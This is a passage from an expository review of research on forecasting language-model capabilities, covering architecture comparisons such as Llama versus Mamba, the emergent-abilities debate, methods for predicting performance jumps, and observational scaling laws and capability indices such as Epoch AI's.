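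Using one training recipe for every architecture kept the comparison simple, but the recipe may have suited some designs better than others. The ranking may also be out of date. Tay and colleagues found the Universal Transformer hard to scale, yet it repeats its layers much as GPT-6 Astra does. Today's looped transformers differ from the 2022 models in many details, so GPT-6 Astra doesn't contradict the experiment. But anyone who had ruled out repeated layers because of the experiment would have been wrong about a leading model four years later.

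Gu and Dao (2023) presented Mamba, a state-space model that is a serious competitor to the transformer. Like a recurrent network, it compresses the text so far into a summary of fixed size, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. Earlier state-space models updated the summary in the same way for every token, but Mamba's update depends on the token, so the model can keep what is relevant and drop the rest.

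Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size at predicting text and on downstream tasks. It also generated text about five times as fast as a transformer of similar size. But their scaling curves stopped at about 1 billion parameters, far below the size GPT-3 had reached three years earlier. Tay's results gave reason to doubt whether the advantage would last in larger models.

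### What a given loss is worth

These comparisons mostly measure how much compute a design needs to reach a given loss. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models that reach the same loss also do equally well on downstream tasks.

The researchers trained two kinds of model from scratch, Llama (a transformer design from Meta) with 417 million parameters and Mamba with 420 million. They added publicly available GPT, Llama and Mamba models, for a total of more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). For each checkpoint, they measured the loss on ordinary text (the validation loss) and on nine sets of questions (the test loss). The test loss depends on how much probability a model assigns to the correct answer given the question, so it can improve even while the model's top answer is still wrong.

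Plotting one loss against the other gives a curve, which they described with the formula

test loss = K × (validation loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on the two kinds of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. A change that makes training more efficient moves a model further along the same curve. If a change puts models on a different curve, the same validation loss corresponds to a different test loss.

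Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one factor at a time. To test architecture, they compared Llama and Mamba models with the same training data and the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The curve shifted substantially with the data but hardly at all with the architecture. The table shows models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu contains educational web pages, C4 contains a broader range of web pages, and the Pile is a mixed collection, used here without its copyrighted parts.

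| Training data | Architecture | Average validation loss | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same average validation loss, but their test losses differed by 0.74. Replacing Llama with Mamba never changed the test loss by more than 0.16. The training data had an especially large effect on MMLU, where Llama's loss was 2.24 after training on FineWeb-Edu and 5.33 after training on C4.

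Changing the tokeniser had a minor effect. Model size, optimisation settings and passage length, which ranged from 1,024 to 3,076 tokens, had almost no effect. A few public models deviated from the expected curve. This might be because they share parameters between their first and last layers, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't test this.

Data also affects how fast loss falls with scale. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers on natural language simplified to varying degrees and found that the scaling exponents changed steadily as the text got simpler.

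Among the designs that Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested, architecture mainly affects how much compute it takes to reach a given loss. Someone who knew a new model's training data and its loss could reasonably estimate its test loss without knowing whether it was a transformer or a state-space model. This favours forecasting how capability will grow over forecasting which architecture will lead. Model types still matter, because the data is part of the training regime.

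Experiments by Tay and colleagues suggest that Mayilvahanan and colleagues go too far when they write that it is hard to argue that other architectures would behave differently. One of Tay's designs replaced attention with lightweight convolutions, which combine each word with its neighbours. Trained on the same text, the smallest version had a pretraining loss of 2.50, almost the same as the smallest transformer's 2.47. After fine-tuning, the transformer scored 73.6 on a reading-comprehension test and the convolutional model only 49.5. Tay and colleagues suggest that some of their tasks require a model to relate separate parts of the input, such as a question and a passage, which convolutions do poorly.

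The two studies used different kinds of model and different tests, so they don't conflict directly. Llama, GPT and Mamba are all successful general-purpose language models, and the close match between loss and ability may hold only among designs that are good at using context. Testers would need to check whether it holds for a new architecture before relying on it.

The experiments also leave out much of how developers now build leading models. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves were small, and all learned to predict the next token with standard methods. None had the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. Because the experiments used short passages, they would also have missed some weaknesses with long texts, like the one Kaplan and colleagues saw in LSTMs.

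Changing the training objective can alter some parts of a scaling law and leave others intact. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies diffusion language models, which learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting it token by token. As the compute budget increased, the best network size and the best amount of data grew at about the same rate, as they do for ordinary language models. But for a given budget, the diffusion models needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Hoffmann's law prescribes, and a correspondingly smaller network.

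### How far small experiments reach

If architecture mainly affects how much compute a model needs, small experiments might be enough to show which design will be more efficient at scale. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this with transformers of 4 million to 268 million parameters. They fitted scaling laws to models of up to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on the larger ones.

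The main obstacle was tuning the settings of each training run, such as the learning rate, because small models are very sensitive to them. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 16 they still couldn't fit one reliably, and with 64 the law was visible but predicted larger models poorly. They needed 256 to get an accurate law.

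Larger models are easier to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. This helps explain why many researchers have found small experiments unreliable, and it is another reason to be cautious about older comparisons that used one recipe for every design. Unlike Pearce and Song, Lourie and colleagues found that how they counted parameters made little difference once they had tuned the models well.

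Even a well-tuned law becomes unreliable far beyond the data. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of the small sizes. The laws' predictions agreed near the data but diverged for larger models, mainly because their estimates of E varied so much. For a very large model trained on a great deal of data, the other two terms in the formula are close to zero, so the prediction is almost entirely the estimate of E. That estimate can be very uncertain, as with Hoffmann's law, where correcting the fit raised E by about 0.12, several times the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

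Lourie and colleagues then tried their method on the old question of whether a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range, should come before or after each block of computation. The original transformer had them after ("post-norm"), but developers later moved them before ("pre-norm"). Researchers took almost three years to settle the question.

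The experiments covered over a hundred combinations of settings for each design at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, and over 500 for post-norm at the two smaller sizes. This took less compute than the number of runs suggests, because one run with a billion parameters uses as much as 1,024 runs at 34 million. Pre-norm was easier to tune and did better over the range tested. Beyond that range, pre-norm stays ahead if both designs are assumed to have the same E, but post-norm appears to overtake it eventually if each has its own.

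Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because they gave more weight to the results near the data and to the difficulty of tuning post-norm. Their choice matches current practice, but they already knew what the field had decided. A stronger test would be to publish a prediction about two new designs before anyone trains them at scale. The method also depends on the finding that equal loss means similar ability, so it works only when the designs learn from the same data.

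### Predicting the winner before training

Experienced researchers often judge a design before testing it. *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how good such judgements are. Each of its 500 questions presents an artificial dataset and three training recipes, with code, and asks which recipe will give the best result. The team ran every recipe from ten random starting points and kept only questions with a consistent winner. In a third of the questions, the recipes share an architecture and differ in areas such as the optimiser, the method that adjusts the parameters during training. In another third, only the architecture differs, and the rest mix the two.

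| Test-taker | Optimiser questions | Architecture questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading language models | 85–87% | 58–61% | About 76% |
| Best of ten human researchers | – | 65% | 66% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% | 33% |

GPT-6 Astra was an exception among the leading models, scoring only 38 per cent on architecture questions. The human score is less certain because each researcher answered just 50 questions, perhaps 17 of them about architecture alone. The average researcher scored 51 per cent overall.

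Ren and colleagues think optimiser questions are easier because they often contain a recognisable clue, such as a learning rate too low for the network to learn much in the time available. To compare architectures, the test-taker has to consider depth, width, normalisation and the nature of the task together. Giving the language models more computation for reasoning did not consistently improve their performance.

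These are small networks on artificial data, so the scores don't show how well anyone could compare designs for a large language model. In some ways, though, the task is easier than forecasting which architecture will lead in a few years, because the test-taker sees all the candidates and their code, and one of them is certain to win.

The language models' answers also depended little on the dataset. Ren and colleagues made pairs of questions with the same three recipes but different datasets, and looked at the pairs in which changing the dataset changed the winner. The models got 46 to 50 per cent of these questions right. Choosing the same recipe for both questions in each pair would score at most 50 per cent.

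## Training experiments on emergent abilities

The comparison of Llama with Mamba used test loss, which can improve while a model still gives wrong answers. A forecaster who can predict a new model's loss therefore still has to predict what the model can do at that loss. Researchers disagree about how predictable this is.

### Abilities that appeared suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases of emergence, in which models performed at about chance up to some scale and far better beyond it. In many of their examples, the model gets a few solved problems in the prompt and no further training. The table gives the scale at which some of these abilities appeared in models including LaMDA and PaLM, two language models from Google.

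| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word meanings in context (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Benefiting from step-by-step prompts in maths problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |

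The scale at which an ability emerges can depend on the model and its training. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 improved sharply at 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA did so only at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues expect better training data to lower these thresholds. In one experiment, fine-tuning on written instructions hurt performance on new tasks in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger models. Soon afterwards, other researchers got this benefit in smaller models with a different transformer design.

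The test of word meanings shows how a jump in performance can mislead people who forecast model types. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance without that change, because it was larger. Anyone who had accepted the developers' explanation would have expected a different type of model to beat chance first.

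### How scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that these jumps come mainly from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a ten-token answer is marked correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, the chance of a perfect answer is *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
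|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Between the second and third rows, accuracy per token rises by less than a fifth, but the exact-match score rises more than fivefold. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge isn't true of real answers, but it produces curves much like the published ones.

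Small tests make the jump look sharper. The model in the first row would give a perfect answer about once in 1,000 attempts, so on a test of 100 questions it would score zero about nine times in ten. A tester who saw that zero would conclude that the model lacked the ability entirely.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how the scoring method and the number of test questions affected the measured performance of four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When answers were scored by exact match, performance on the longer ones jumped with model size. When the same answers were scored by the number of corrections needed, performance improved smoothly. The researchers then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match.

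They also examined BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests. Only 4 of its 39 main metrics showed jumps that earlier researchers had labelled as emergent, and two of these accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases. One was exact match, and the other gave a mark when the model's most probable option was correct. That share would be weak evidence if most tasks used these two metrics, because they would then account for most jumps anyway. But BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and the jumps rarely appeared under the other metrics.

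The effect isn't limited to transformers. Schaeffer and colleagues used strict metrics to produce apparent jumps in image-processing networks of several architectures, including convolutional ones, on tasks where they knew of no reported jumps. A tester can therefore make an ability appear emergent in almost any type of model.

### Replies to the scoring argument

One reply is that people often need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong token may not run, for example. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that the measure that matters for policy may be all-or-nothing. In that case, a smooth metric helps forecasters only if they can reliably convert it into that measure. In the ten-token example, they can do this by calculating the exact-match score from the predicted accuracy per token.

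For many real tasks, nobody knows how to convert loss into a score. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed close to chance, but they couldn't predict from this at what scale the scores would jump. They also observed jumps on classification tasks, where partial credit makes no sense because the answer is a single choice.

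*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. Du and colleagues trained over 30 transformers from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokeniser, varying almost nothing except model size and amount of data. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and up to 3 trillion tokens of training data. About every 43 billion tokens, Du and colleagues tested a checkpoint on 12 sets of questions, and they plotted the scores against pretraining loss.

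Models of different sizes got about the same scores at the same loss. On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, a set of school maths problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11 per cent.

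Du and colleagues therefore propose to define emergence by loss instead of size. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach a lower loss than a larger one, which explains why it can beat the larger model at a supposedly emergent task.

To check the scoring argument, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The first, the probability given to the correct answer, stayed flat and then began to rise near the same threshold. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest), so lower is better. Its trend also changed near the threshold, but it had already been improving before then.

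Du and colleagues discount this early improvement because a Brier score can improve without the model learning any answers. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random and gives it a 70 per cent probability and the others 10 per cent each. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it learns to give every option 25 per cent, its score improves to 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the correct answer.

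The threshold is good evidence that metrics don't explain every jump. But it applies less widely than the paper's title suggests, since it appeared on only 4 of 12 tests. The continuous metrics covered just two of those four, both multiple-choice exams. The value of 2.2 also applies only to this mixture of text and this tokeniser. Snell and colleagues, using different models, likewise found that a jump remained on MMLU and on a test of common sense when they scored by probability.

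### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

A smooth curve can still be hard to extrapolate. In a later work, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how testers turn a model's probabilities into marks on multiple-choice questions. The calculation has three steps:

1. The model assigns a probability to the correct answer, out of everything it could write.
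2. The tester discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.
3. The model gets a mark if the correct option has the highest probability.

Scaling laws describe how the probability of text that actually occurs increases with scale, but they give no information about the particular wrong answers an examiner lists. The invented numbers below show how a model can improve at the first step but lose the mark at the third.

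| | Correct option | Wrong option A | Wrong option B | Wrong option C | Correct option's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 50% |
| Larger model | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 37.5% |

The larger model assigns three times as much probability to the correct answer as the smaller model does, but eight times as much to a tempting wrong answer. This could happen if the larger model had learned what kind of answer fits the question, but not which one is right.

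Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much these steps weaken the correlation between a model's training compute and its result on each question, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions when they used the probability from the first step, but for only about 40 per cent after the second step. Converting the probabilities to right or wrong reduced the correlation further. The Brier score gave almost no improvement over the second step, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

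This qualifies the 2023 argument. Replacing a strict metric with a continuous one can remove an apparent jump, but the new metric still won't track compute closely if it involves the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers could fit separate scaling laws to the wrong options. A tester could also store the probability of the correct answer before rescaling, which takes no extra work if the model's developer makes it available.

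### Attempts to predict a jump

The easiest case is a task on which models have already begun to succeed. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple with transformers of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted a law that goes directly from training compute C to accuracy Q:

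−log Q = A/C^α

A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. The law gives an S-shaped curve. If accuracy starts at 0.2 per cent and α is 0.3, four successive tenfold increases in compute raise accuracy to about 4, 20, 45 and 67 per cent. Someone who tested only the first and third models would see a jump from almost nothing to 20 per cent, although both results follow the same smooth law.

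Krajewski and colleagues fitted the constants to smaller runs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and the largest average error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. They also tested the usual two-stage method, which first predicts the probability of the correct answers and then converts it to accuracy. In that comparison, the two-stage predictions were off by more than 4 points on average and the direct ones by 1.5, because errors in the first stage carried over into the second.

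However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the direct law only to results at least 5 points above chance, because lower results were too noisy. They found that predictions became reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which differed by task. The law's constants also depend on the training data. Models trained only on the web pages in C4 stayed at chance on code and mathematics, whereas models trained on a mixture that included code and worked maths problems improved predictably on both.

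*Unlock Predictable Scaling from Emergent Abilities* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method for measuring much weaker abilities. It has the model attempt a question until it succeeds, up to about 100,000 times, and estimates the success rate from the number of attempts. In a pilot study, a model with 410 million parameters solved none of 41 puzzles about films described in emojis with one attempt at each, but solved 31 with up to 10,000 attempts at each.

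Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict how well the largest would write code. Their law has the same form as the one above, with the number of parameters in place of compute. The prediction was within 0.05 per cent of the actual result. But one of the smaller models had 1.5 billion parameters, so the largest was at most 1.6 times the size of the next largest, which means about 2.6 times the compute if both used their usual ratio of data to parameters.

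Some tasks improved faster than the law predicted, and Hu and colleagues call only these tasks "emergent." Exact-match scoring alone can't explain the faster improvement if the model improves at the same rate on every token in an answer, because requiring ten correct tokens instead of one multiplies the constant A by ten and leaves the form of the law unchanged. Hu and colleagues suggest that the faster improvement comes from the formation of circuits, which are groups of network components that together carry out a particular operation.

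The method suits tasks that a computer can check automatically and that a model can't pass by guessing. It doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses hide the small differences it is meant to detect. It would also be too expensive for tests in which each attempt takes hours or needs an expert to judge it.

Snell and colleagues attempted the hardest case, in which every available model is still at chance. They used the fact that fine-tuning a model on a task brings the ability out earlier:

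1. Take a series of checkpoints from a small model that can't do the task when prompted.
2. Fine-tune each on different amounts of example data. With more examples, the ability appears in weaker checkpoints.
3. Fit a curve that relates the number of examples, D, to the pretraining loss at which the ability appears, E. They used E = k × (log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are fitted constants.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that a tester would put in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should gain the ability without fine-tuning.

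They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and compared its predictions with the losses of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss, which was the margin they had set for success. That margin is fairly generous, because the corrected Chinchilla law predicts losses for Gopher and Chinchilla that differ by only 0.026.

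They then removed the best checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. The method could predict the jump from models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on a grammar test and 1.9 times less on a common-sense test. On GSM8K, one prediction failed between two that succeeded. Shah and colleagues cited growth rates that multiply effective compute by about 11 a year. At those rates, the method would give between three and seven months of warning.

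| Method | What the available models must be able to do | Farthest prediction checked, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct law (Krajewski and colleagues) | Score at least 5 points above chance | 6.7 times |
| Repeated attempts (Hu and colleagues) | Succeed once in many thousands of attempts | At most about 2.6 times |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Show the ability after fine-tuning | 1.9 to 4.3 times |

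Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they couldn't check. Meta's Llama 2 solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test, even with 70 billion parameters. The researchers predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta scaled up the same model on the same data. By comparison, OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's results from models with 1,000 times less compute, but on tasks that smaller models could already partly do.

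All three teams worked with transformers. Snell and colleagues warn that their curves may not apply to state-space models or to models trained in other ways, since such models might have different abilities at the same loss. The close match between Llama and Mamba suggests that the curves would still largely apply to at least some other architectures. Snell and colleagues also doubt that fine-tuning on one task will work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

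### How many tasks improve predictably

Methods like these look best on benchmarks where performance changes predictably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) classified all 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found that performance followed a simple function of the loss on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. The other 28 showed five irregular patterns: larger models did worse, scores rose and fell, scores jumped suddenly, there was no trend, or there was too much noise to see one. Emergence, which corresponds to the sudden jumps, therefore accounts for only some of the irregular tasks.

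The patterns also varied with the details of the experiment. In Gadre's data, scores on a common-sense test went up and down as models improved, but in a second study that used another version of the test, they rose smoothly. Scores on a set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in the second study, apparently because the models' losses covered too narrow a range.

Forecasters who compare training data could reach opposite conclusions depending on which text they use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another web collection. On a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better when the researchers measured the loss on web text, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code.

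The 39 per cent figure comes from one set of experiments, and others could give a different result. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might make more tasks predictable. In their 2026 work on small experiments, they argue that scaling laws for downstream tasks have the same tuning problems as scaling laws for loss, and that these problems compound over several stages of training. Part of the irregularity may therefore come from badly tuned models, and repeating the experiments on the 46 tasks with thorough tuning would show how much.

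Chance may explain some of the remaining jumps. Training starts from random parameter values, so two runs with the same settings can produce models with somewhat different abilities. Each point in the graphs by Wei and colleagues is a single model, and a jump between neighbouring sizes could partly reflect one lucky run. Ruling this out would require training several models from different random seeds at each size, which is affordable for small networks but extremely expensive for large ones. Some jumps do seem to remain when the metric changes. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite Zhao and colleagues, who call certain breakthroughs "stubbornly emergent".

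Krajewski and colleagues' high accuracy is compatible with the low share of predictable tasks, because they used 12 popular benchmarks, a single modern training recipe and only results clearly above chance. A team with similar control over its models could expect similar accuracy on similar tasks. An outside forecaster who doesn't know the training data and wants to predict performance on a task nobody has studied is in a much worse position.

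### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) distinguishes two claims that people may mean when they say "scaling works." The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's error on new data falls as a power law of training compute. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge as the error falls.

The usual argument that lower loss leads to new abilities is based on compression. To predict text it has never seen, a model has to find regularities instead of memorising examples, and the best summary of those regularities may be a model of the world that produced the text. A lower loss would then mean a better understanding of the world, and new abilities would follow. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin note that the mathematical support for this argument is disputed.

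They consider the weak hypothesis easy to falsify, since the loss might stop falling as developers add compute, but uninteresting unless it is connected to abilities. They object that the strong hypothesis doesn't state which abilities will emerge or when. If abilities are unpredictable by definition, no result can count against the claim that larger models will have new ones.

For example, GPT-3's failure on the word-meaning test didn't refute the strong hypothesis, because a larger model might still succeed. When PaLM did succeed, people counted this as evidence for the hypothesis. Had PaLM failed too, supporters of the hypothesis could have asked for an even larger model.

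The charge is fair for the general claim but weaker for some specific ones. Du and colleagues would be wrong if a model trained on their data reached a loss well below 2.2 and still scored no better than chance on maths problems. The forecast for Llama 2 is for a particular task and range of sizes. Both are versions of the strong hypothesis that an experiment could refute. But they concern existing tests, and they don't help predict an ability for which nobody has written a test.

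Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also question whether the tests measure abilities. Psychologists know roughly which abilities people have and how children acquire them, which helps them design tests. There is no comparable theory for AI systems, so a jump in a benchmark score may not show that the model has gained the ability named in the benchmark's title. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers choose several metrics and register their predictions before training the larger model.

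### Emergence and precursor tests

Surprising abilities are a problem for forecasters, who may not be able to predict what the next model can do even when loss falls smoothly. They are also a problem for testers who rely on precursor capabilities appearing well before the dangerous ones.

When strict scoring causes the jump, a precursor task can work well as a warning. For example, a dangerous task might have ten steps, all of which must succeed, and its precursor five steps of the same kind. A model completes the precursor half the time once its accuracy per step reaches 87 per cent, but it needs 93 per cent to do the same on the dangerous task. If accuracy per step follows the direct law with α at 0.3, reaching 93 per cent takes about ten times as much compute as reaching 87 per cent. Testers who recorded how many steps the model completed would have even more warning.

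A threshold in the loss is much harder to prepare for. Du and colleagues found thresholds on four tests, which covered exams and maths problems in two languages. Models began to improve on all four at about the same loss, so none could have given early warning of improvement on the others. Scores on the eight easier tests had been rising steadily, with no sign that the harder abilities were about to appear.

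Fine-tuning a current model gives testers some warning, because the fine-tuned model can show an ability that a stronger model will later have without fine-tuning. Testers don't have to fit a curve or guess what the next model will look like, but they do need examples of the task to train on. For the most dangerous capabilities, those examples may be difficult to obtain or unsafe to collect.

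## Statistical studies of released models

Few evaluation teams can afford to train a series of models themselves, but developers have released hundreds of models, and many of their benchmark scores are public. Researchers can fit one statistical model to all these systems and make forecasts without specifying a future architecture. But they can't change one factor at a time, as the training experiments did, and released models differ in architecture, data, size and post-training (the training that follows next-word prediction) all at once.

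### A few abilities behind many benchmarks

A scaling law for a single family of models, such as Meta's Llama 2, usually has only three to five sizes to work with. Pooling several families gives more data, but the same amount of compute produces different abilities in different families. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, assume that all families share a few underlying abilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into them. Their study drew on about 100 public models and had four steps:

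1. They collected the scores of 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and a programming test called HumanEval.
2. They looked for weighted sums of the scores that captured as much as possible of the variation between models. Three of these sums, called principal components, captured about 97 per cent, and the first alone captured nearly 80 per cent. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.
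3. Within each family, they plotted the components against the logarithm of training compute and found nearly straight lines.
4. They fitted an S-shaped curve that converts the components into a score on some other task.

Two formulas summarise the result:

S = θ log C + ν

score = σ(β · S + α), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

S stands for the three components and C for training compute. Each family has its own θ and ν, which describe its efficiency. Each task has its own β and α, which are the same for every family. Suppose a model from one family reaches a certain S with 10²² operations and a model from another family needs 10²³ to reach it. The formulas predict the same task scores for both models.

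Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models, none with more training compute than the smallest Llama 2, and used them to predict 30 stronger ones. They chose four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With so many models on the graph, the jumps turned into steep but smooth curves. Models that did only slightly better than chance were often enough to predict where stronger ones would begin to succeed. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse.

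The method also predicted from weaker chat models how well GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 would perform as agents, although two models make a small test. Programming scores strongly influenced these predictions. A small team could copy the approach cheaply. When Ruan and colleagues predicted how much step-by-step prompting would help stronger models, using 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as using all 47.

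These predictions start from a model's benchmark scores, so someone has to build and test the model first. A forecaster can extend the line from the third step to an unreleased member of a known family, but θ and ν are unknown for a new family.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* that the earlier method fits poorly and predicts weakly because it estimates a separate coefficient for each combination of model family and benchmark. In their model, size and training data have the same effect in every family, and a hidden term for each family raises or lowers its abilities. They compare this term to a firm's efficiency in turning inputs into outputs. Because they assume that the hidden terms follow a normal distribution, they can also give a range for an untested model's predicted score.

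### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing models once most of them score close to 100 per cent. Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams, and item response theory solves it by placing pupils and questions on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this for models and whole benchmarks, using the formula

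score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent.

The formula can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1.

- Model A takes only the easy test and scores 27 per cent, which puts it 10 points below that test's difficulty.
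- Model B scores 73 per cent on the easy test and 27 per cent on the hard one. It is 10 points above the first and 10 below the second, so the tests are 20 points apart.
- Model C takes only the hard test and scores 73 per cent, which puts it 10 points above that test.

Model C is therefore 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 points above model A. In practice, a computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They did not use release dates, compute or architecture in the fit.

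Epoch AI, the research organisation that led this work, regularly updates a version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). The table gives the formula's results at three levels of the index.

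| Index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 167 | 85% | 99% |

ARC-AGI separates models well when their abilities are close to its difficulty, but it saturates sooner. WeirdML stays informative over a wider range.

Models with similar general ability can have different strengths, which a single number does not show. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index even if it is very capable in its own field. A team worried about biology or hacking would therefore need a separate scale for that field. Epoch AI publishes one for cybersecurity.

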